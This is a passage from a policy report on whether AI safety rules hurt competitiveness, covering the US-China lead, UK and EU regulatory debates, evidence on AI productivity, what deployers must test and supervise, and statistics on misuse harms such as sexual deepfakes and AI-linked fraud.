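Estimates of the US lead over China vary widely. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Yet by December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's score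 of 65. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) points out that Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests in late October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old tests and twelfth on the new ones.

A country's lead in AI is more useful to measure in months than in percentages, because rules cause delays. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that such figures depend on the method, because companies release models at intervals and scores rarely match exactly. For example, if American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October,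 the lag is nine months measured from the January model and three months measured from the July one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which gives a lag of six months.

### Chips matter more than rules

The US has a much larger advantage in computing power than in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee:

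1. They counted the cooling units on satellite images of the Huawei site and estimated how much heat the units could remove. This implied that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.
2. They used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips the buildings probably contained. About 113,000 seemed to be running.
3. They converted these into the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

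Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much capacity as the Huawei site. Even at the top of the range, the Huawei site would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

National figures are more representative than a comparison of two sites, and they also favour the US. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. They say American export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up. Buildings and electricity are less of a problem for China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, against 56 in the US by the end of 2026. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say China's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap.

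Chinese companies have partly made up for their lack of chips by smuggling in Nvidia chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models. The US government and American AI companies moved to block all three practices in November, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a personal newsletter. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from a range of three to six. A safety law would leave these restrictions in place.

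### How much of the lead would a rule cost?

The answer depends on whether a rule delays the release of models or slows the research behind them. If every new American model had to wait 30 days for government tests, the longest period in Executive Order 14409, a seven-month lead would shrink to six months. It would stay there as long as companies kept working on their next models during the wait.

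The effect of a rule that slowed research would grow over time. If American progress became 10% slower and Chinese progress did not change, the American lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year and disappear in about six years. Fear of China is therefore a fairly weak argument against testing before release, but a much stronger one against a rule that slows only American research.

Both calculations assume that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. To the extent that Chinese developers learn by copying released American models, a later release slows them too. But 祁 thinks recursive self-improvement may be helping the US pull ahead again. In that case, a small head start can grow, and a month's delay could reduce the US lead by more than a month.

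China also requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. These checks largely concern political content, so they are a poor model for safety testing, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite them.

China may also be pursuing a different goal. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If widespread use matters more than reaching artificial general intelligence, rules that make AI hard to use in hospitals and factories are a greater risk to the US than tests on a few frontier models.

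### The British argument: companies would withhold their models

Britain has no lead over China in AI to protect, but Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds is concerned that it might lose access to the most advanced models if independent testing before release became a legal duty. He told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that he opposed such a law for this reason, and that no single country could pass one alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, adds that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds thinks British law can do only so much because developers are concentrated in the US and China.

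The government had sounded more open in September, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds is right that a company could stay away, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. But Britain had no law on testing when that happened and AISI lost its early access. The White House both caused and ended the interruption. Avoiding legislation may please American companies without protecting Britain from a decision by the American government.

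South Korea is a useful comparison because it has fewer people than Britain and has passed a law that requires developers of large AI models to manage their risks. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, about nine months after parliament passed the law. This is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a stricter British law, since the maximum fine in South Korea is only about $20,000. It does show that a medium-sized country can legislate without driving the leading companies away.

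Britain could reduce the risk by asking for evidence that companies already produce for the EU. Withdrawing from Britain to avoid sending a copy of an existing test report would make little commercial sense. Demanding early access to the model itself is more likely to cause trouble, because the White House has already objected to that once.

Reynolds also told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Nobody serious claims that a law alone would do that. Narayan's answer is to strengthen the country's defences as well as test models (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Better defences would protect Britain against models that never go on sale there, but defenders cannot learn from them what the next model can do.

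### The European argument: companies need more time

In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk products and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. The European Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed a delay as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws.

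| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
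| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |

The companies therefore got most of what they wanted for high-risk products, but no pause for general-purpose models. They also had a practical argument for a delay, because the technical standards for compliance were late. A company could have faced a legal duty before anyone had settled what would satisfy it. Even people who support the rules could reasonably accept a delay for that reason. But the delay does not show that the rules themselves would have made European companies less competitive. The executives made that claim in their letter without measuring the effect.

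### Have rules driven away investment or products?

The best evidence that technology rules have economic costs comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. Economists found that venture investment in European technology firms then fell relative to investment in American ones. Another study found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the rate of new apps fell by half. But the GDPR applies to almost every firm that handles personal data, while safety rules for frontier models apply to a few very rich companies.

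Companies have also launched AI products late in Europe. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023, and launched it there two months later after talks with the Irish data protection regulator. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, blaming competition law. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could handle images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The companies blamed privacy rules, competition rules or regulation in general, not a duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Companies also have an interest in blaming laws they want changed.

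When Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT outright in spring 2023, the output of Italian programmers on the website GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days. It then recovered as people found ways around the ban. This supports Reynolds' concern, because it suggests that losing access to a widely used model can reduce output, though the drop in this case was brief.

Safety rules can't explain why most countries are behind. Stanford's figures for 2024 show $109 billion of private investment in AI in the US and $4.5 billion in Britain, which had no AI law either. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reports a warning that Britain will end up buying AI instead of developing it unless ministers urgently invest in domestic firms. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since California passed its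 frontier AI law, but that law is light, so their staying is little evidence of what a ban on releasing dangerous models would do.

### Can safety help an industry?

Supporters of regulation argue that people are more willing to use AI they trust. In a 2025 KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it. But 66% already used AI regularly, which means many people use systems they do not trust. Rules are more likely to affect cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks, which have to justify their purchases to others.

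Safety work can also be a business in its own right. Assurance means checking whether an AI system works as its supplier claims, for example by testing or auditing it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the assurance sector has created 12,500 jobs in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government forecasts that, with the right policies, the sector could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

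That forecast deserves some scepticism. To get from £1 billion to £20 billion in six years, the sector would have to grow by about 65% a year. Even with a target date of 2035, it would have to grow by about 31% a year for 11 years. The government's own forecast in November 2024 was only about £6.5 billion by 2035. The study behind the current figures counted 524 firms, but only 84 specialised in AI assurance, and the rest included consultancies that mostly do other things.

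More importantly, the money one British company earns from an audit is a cost to the company that pays for it. The country gains if the audit prevents harm, helps to sell the product or brings in a foreign customer. Otherwise, the audit only moves money from one company to another. The forecast also fits badly with Reynolds' position. Firms buy audits mainly when a law, an insurer or a customer demands one, and a government that rules out mandatory testing gives up one of the easiest ways to create demand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using public procurement instead. AISI would help to set the standard, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet it.

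An accident could do far more damage to an industry than testing does. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down all of its nuclear reactors for almost two years. Germany, which had had no such accident, brought forward the closure of its own. Sometimes the damage is mostly limited to one company. In 2023 a driverless car from the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

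The American AI industry may be more exposed to such an accident than the Chinese one. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier champions against dozens of strong Chinese developers. If an accident forced one of the three to stop, the US would lose a large part of its frontier capacity. Rules that prevented the accident would protect the American lead, although nobody can say how likely a rule is to prevent one.

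### What should countries without a frontier developer regulate?

AI middle powers face a version of the British problem, since they have to govern models built by companies they can't license or tax. The policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that they should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasons. The EU's AI Act has faced repeated delays, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. The US government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, so foreign rules and treaties will not bind it. Technology laws used to spread abroad partly because few politicians were paying attention, and now many are.

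The opposing view relies on the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt a large market's rules everywhere because running two systems costs more. Many firms rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Schwab and colleagues cite two researchers who disagree about whether AI works the same way:

- Christoph argues that AI compliance is easy to divide by country. A developer can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers full documentation and give everyone else the minimum.
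- Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the global standard for companies that sign it.

Each is probably right about different duties. A company can easily restrict a risk report to Europe, but it cannot secure a model's weights in Europe alone. When it finds and fixes a flaw for the EU, it normally fixes it for everyone. The effect depends on timing, because a requirement is much harder to build into a model after training. It also fails if a company doesn't offer the model in Europe.

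Leicht's advice is awkward for competitiveness because rules on use fall on local hospitals, banks and employers, while rules on frontier models fall mainly on rich foreign companies. The EU's omnibus did nearly the opposite, delaying duties on high-risk uses and keeping those on model developers. This is cheaper for most European businesses, but people wait longer for protection when, for instance, software rejects their job application. Leicht's approach is more realistic for a country whose market is too small to influence developers. A country can regulate both uses and developers if it keeps its demands on developers close to the EU's.

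### Would an international agreement remove the disadvantage?

If every country with a frontier developer adopted the same rules, none would lose ground by following them. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Britain also favours international rules over its own, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

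The United States and China have shown little interest in agreeing on AI guardrails. Before a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, Trump said he wanted to leave the issue "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But an agreement between the two would remove most of the disadvantage of having safety rules, even if other UN members took years to join, because the two countries have nearly all the leading developers.

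Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but the estimate of its computing power in the Epoch AI comparison had a fourfold range, and no image shows what the chips are training. Inspectors would need access to the sites or to records of how companies used them.

Qiao and colleagues propose more modest steps towards this, including comparable safety tests, shared methods for checking whether companies keep their commitments, and joint reporting of incidents. Contributors to their report include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as European safety groups, although it does not speak for any government. Qiao and colleagues also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments could begin with these arrangements, because such warnings help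 a rival avoid an accident without giving it a better model. The UN's Global Dialogue next meets in May 2027, about halfway through the year Guterres has allowed.

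## How much does generative AI raise productivity, and what must its adopters do?

Generative AI can make people much faster at particular tasks, such as answering customers or writing code. Most firms have not yet seen much effect on their output or profits, and the effect on national productivity is still hard to detect. To get these gains, deployers usually have to reorganise their work. They also have to test and supervise the AI in their own setting, which no developer can do for them.

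### Experiments on single tasks

The best-known early result comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents at a software company as the company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced worked only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers.

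METR got a very different result in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. It randomly decided whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

The models in both studies are now old. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a larger trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among developers from the original study, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among new recruits it cut the time by 4%, with a confidence interval that also included zero.

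METR thinks these estimates are unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks METR assigned to the no-AI group. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

A newer study design gives everyone the same task, which avoids the problem of choosing tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot measures how much the tools have improved, not how much they help compared with having no AI.

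Two other experiments tested who benefits. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with the assistant, and less educated people gained most. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject. AI improved the average result, but people who were bad at questioning it and checking its answers gained little or did worse.

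The tasks may explain the difference. An assistant can do much of a business exercise itself, but someone learning a new subject has to notice when the assistant is wrong.

### Use and profit in firms

Estimates of how many organisations use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten, mainly because surveys ask different people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a low figure because it counts firms of every size, and most American firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the same survey but also weights each firm by its number of employees.

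*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people, over a third of them at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion.

| Survey | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
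| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms weighted by employees, November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents' organisations, regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The official American figure for AI adoption has since reached 25% of workplaces, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Use is often limited: 57% of American firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions, and the executives in the four-country survey use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A Gallup study found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

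In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents who use AI at work say it has improved their own productivity, but only 37% say it has added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% report both "significant" value from AI and a contribution of at least 5% of profit. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so its respondents may be keener on the technology than most managers. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

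Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that labour productivity tends to be higher where more companies use AI, especially for image recognition and automating processes. But more productive firms are also more likely to adopt AI, so the correlation does not show how much of the difference AI caused.

### Why large task gains can disappear

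A task is only part of a job. On a personal website, Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of producing software. Suppose that it takes 30% of a team's hours:

1. If AI halves the time spent on coding, the team's total hours fall by 15%.
2. If only half the coding is suitable for AI, they fall by 7.5%.
3. If checking the AI's code adds work equal to 4% of the team's hours, the saving shrinks to 3.5%.

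Coding is twice as fast where the team uses AI, but the team as a whole saves less than an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. If its members spend that time on longer meetings, the firm's accounts will show no gain, and the firm still has to pay for the AI. About one in five McKinsey respondents say that operating costs have limited their organisation's use of AI.

The time savings are also concentrated among few workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 American workers online for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). A third said they used AI at least monthly and that it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the total hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and METR's first trial shows how wrong such estimates can be.

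Productivity gains also depend on which tasks AI speeds up. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how they collaborate. Saving an hour on writing a report may make little difference to when it is finished if approval still takes a week.

Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity. If every accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns at lower cost and competition then pushes down the price, customers gain but the firms' profits may not change.

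Firms can keep more of the benefit by redesigning the whole process. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of the high performers (the 6% with the largest gains) had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But there were only 92 high performers, and successful firms may find it easier to reorganise.

AI developers are an exception to the general picture. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast at Anthropic as before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of Anthropic's work is coding and running experiments on computers, which current models do well. Hospitals and building firms have much less of this work.

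### Forecasts for whole economies

American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but the rise mostly began before generative AI spread. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on national productivity growth still appears small, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

How large is a matter of dispute. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American productivity by at most about 0.7% over ten years. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs forecast 9%. A simple formula shows where they part:

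productivity gain ≈ share of work that AI changes × average saving on that work

| | Acemoglu | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI changes | 4.6% | 25% |
| Average saving on that work | 14.4% | 36% (implied by the other two figures) |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 9% |

The biggest difference between the forecasts is the share of work they assume AI will affect. Using 25% in Acemoglu's calculation would alone raise the forecast from 0.7% to 3.6%. The rest of the gap comes from what they assume happens to the affected work and workers, since Briggs also counts the output of people who move to new jobs.

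Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work, then assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of that within ten years. The 23% came from a study of the cost of computer vision, and it now looks too low because models have since become far more capable. But firms would have to use AI much more widely than they do today to reach 25%. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect a gain of 1.4% over three years, or about 4.7% over ten at the same rate. That is between the two forecasts, though the executives are predicting a sharp change from the previous three years.

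### Who gains and who loses work

People who already have good jobs report most of the benefits. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 59% of workers with a graduate degree said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those with only a high school education. The figure was 74% in information technology but only 26% in health care and social assistance. AI may help less educated people more when experimenters give them access to it, as Gálvez and Lombardi found, but people with less education are less likely to use it at work.

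Some of the time saved goes to the employer. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer expects more of them than before, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

Job losses from AI have so far been modest. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month. Lichtenberg notes that the count misses jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, while construction linked to data centres has employed 319,000 more people than its trend would predict.

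More layoffs could come in a recession, when companies have tended to make the job cuts that automation allows. Goldman thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Such predictions have often exceeded what happened. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had.

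The evidence on young workers is mixed. A Stanford study from August 2026 found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been (Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Unemployment among young technology workers has also risen above the rate for the whole sector. But the Federal Reserve paper finds only some effect on people early in their careers and small, mixed effects on the labour market overall.

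Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are the hardest hit and that finding new work takes about five weeks longer. AI may therefore make it harder for young people to get a first job and for older people to get another one.

### What deployers have to do themselves

A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't know a housing office's rules, which of the office's letters could make someone homeless, or whether staff have time to read them. NIST covers the adopter's part of the work in its *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, a voluntary guide that lists 12 kinds of risk and more than 200 possible actions. The profile warns organisations against judging a system from a few anecdotes.

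**Testing on real cases.** In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff actually do. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own capabilities index.

Two British government trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 show why testers should check the quality of the finished work as well as the time it took. In the larger trial, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to about 1,000 staff and observed some people doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel.

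The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. Newer models would probably do better on some of these tasks, so tests are worth repeating whenever the supplier changes the model.

A basic test doesn't need specialists. An organisation can take 50 old cases with known answers, including some odd ones, and have experienced staff mark the AI's work against a standard they set beforehand. At 15 minutes a case, this takes about 12 hours. But even if the AI makes no serious mistakes in 50 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a serious mistake. That is more testing than an organisation needs if the AI will draft a newsletter, but too little if it will decide who gets a benefit.

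Adopters need effective human review, because people often trust a fluent answer. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, the researchers included a task on which they expected the AI to mislead its users. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without. Deloitte used AI to help produce a report for the Australian government, and someone at the firm presumably read it before sending it, but it contained invented references. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

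Review can also use up the time that AI saves. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 letters will take more than eight hours and probably not check any of them properly. It makes more sense to read every letter that could lead to someone losing their home, and a sample of the rest. Managers can test whether reviewers are paying attention by including a few letters with known mistakes. Reviewers also need the authority to reject what the AI produces, and should not be given targets that penalize them for being slow.

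About a third of the AI users surveyed by Lazer and colleagues had received formal training from their employer. Of these, 83% said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of users without training. Employers may train the people whose jobs suit AI best, so training probably explains only part of the difference. The experiment by Anand and Idan provides firmer evidence that giving people a map of the concepts they have to learn makes their results less uneven. This suggests that a standard way of working can protect the least skilled users.

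Staff need to know what counts as an incident, whom to tell, and how to stop the system. NIST's profile recommends setting up procedures for this and keeping records. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities.

A named person should be responsible for each use of AI, with the power to approve it and to end it. Otherwise the manager may assume that the IT department has checked the system, while the IT department assumes that the supplier has. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

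The high performers in McKinsey's survey are more likely than other respondents to have decided when a person must check the AI's output, and to guard against unauthorised actions by AI. This suggests that firms don't have to choose between careful use and profit, though it doesn't prove that careful use raises profits.

### Can small firms and public services manage alone?

Small firms can mostly meet these requirements for low-risk uses. A shop that uses AI to write product descriptions can make the owner responsible, try a few dozen examples and read each description before publishing it. A small firm that wants to screen job applicants or advise patients would find this much harder, because it has too few past cases for a convincing test, no security specialist, and little power to make a supplier explain why a model has changed. A guide with more than 200 possible actions is also of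 limited use to a firm with five employees.

Small firms are already behind in using AI. Colajanni found that they lagged behind large companies in every European country studied, and Lichtenberg reports that growth in use has slowed among American workplaces with fewer than ten employees. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at the largest organisations said theirs had put AI agents into wide use, compared with 22% at smaller ones, a share unchanged from a year earlier. Extra duties could widen this gap if small firms had to meet them without help.

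Public services often have more cases and staff than private firms, but their mistakes can be worse because people cannot switch to another provider. A local council should not have to repeat a trial that a central government department has already run on the same product, so the British Copilot trials are useful to councils, particularly the unflattering results, which a supplier would have had little reason to publish.

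Public bodies already provide some practical help. NIST's guidance is free, and the EU's Digital Innovation Hubs offer training and let small firms try a technology before they invest in it. Chambers of commerce, some of which are public bodies, help firms choose suitable uses and build skills.

The most useful addition would be shared sets of test cases for common jobs, such as answering benefit enquiries or summarising medical notes, with results for each new model. A public body could spread the cost of several hundred carefully marked cases over thousands of deployers. Each deployer would still have to add its own cases and supervise its staff, but it could start with a tested product instead of relying on the supplier's claims.

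## How much harm does misuse do?

Misuse of generative AI already harms many people, most visibly through sexual images and fraud, but nobody has a reliable total. Cyberattacks carried out with AI are well documented, but there are few counts of them. Most of the evidence on biological weapons comes from tests of what people could do with AI. In every case it is hard to tell how much of the harm would have happened without AI.

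### Marginal risk

The harm people do with a model can be much larger than the harm the model adds. Suppose a fraudster who used to steal $100,000 a year starts using AI and steals $130,000. Only the extra $30,000 counts towards the marginal risk, even if AI wrote every message the victims received.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it. They were writing about open-weight models, but the steps work for any model:

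1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with AI of their own.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete.

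Evidence for the fourth step can come from an uplift trial, in which some volunteers can use the model and others have only ordinary tools. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or 1.5-fold. Researchers assign the volunteers at random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled. Nobody could ethically run such a trial on defrauding pensioners or abusing children, so researchers count cases of those crimes instead. Those counts don't show what the offenders would have done without AI.

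The answer also depends on what "without the model" means. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the new model Beam with the existing Kimi K3 instead of with web search. That is reasonable, because a novice attacker could already use Kimi K3. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival and each adds 10% to the danger, ten releases will multiply it by 2.6 without any single test looking alarming. Reflection's trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

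### Sexual images and child abuse material

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight image models added considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of others without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but that took skill. With an adapted model, someone with no training can make images of a particular person on a laptop or phone.

Later figures suggest the problem has grown quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count includes only videos its analysts found and recognised as AI-generated, and recognising them gets harder as the technology improves.

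Surveys can reach victims who never contacted anyone. A study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The estimate is extrapolated from what a sample of children told interviewers, so it may miss children who don't know that such images of them exist or don't want to talk about them.

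The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that X's Grok tool produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group scaled up its results from a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. It did not look at the original photos or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the images were made without consent.

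The main American centre for reports of child abuse material received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it collected for training AI. The total therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly Amazon searched, and is a poor guide to how much material offenders made with AI.

### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's report on online crime in 2025 was its first to count AI-linked fraud separately. Criminals used AI to make fake social media profiles, identity documents, cloned voices and videos of public figures or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The overall figures below come from PPC Land, the investment fraud figures from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the figures on older victims from AARP, an American organisation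 for older people.

| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | Linked to AI | All online crime | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Losses of people aged 60 and over | $352 million | $7.7 billion | 4.6% |

The average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. AI may make fraud more convincing, but the difference could also come from the type of crime, since investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-linked losses and tends to involve large sums. Older people's share of losses is about the same in AI-linked crime (39%) as in online crime generally (37%), so there is little sign here that AI has changed whom fraudsters steal from.

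These are the best official figures on fraud, but they count complaints that mention AI, and victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. The FBI says the true numbers may be higher. The figures could also include complaints about fraud committed without AI, for instance where a fraudster promised profits from a non-existent AI trading system.

### Cyberattacks

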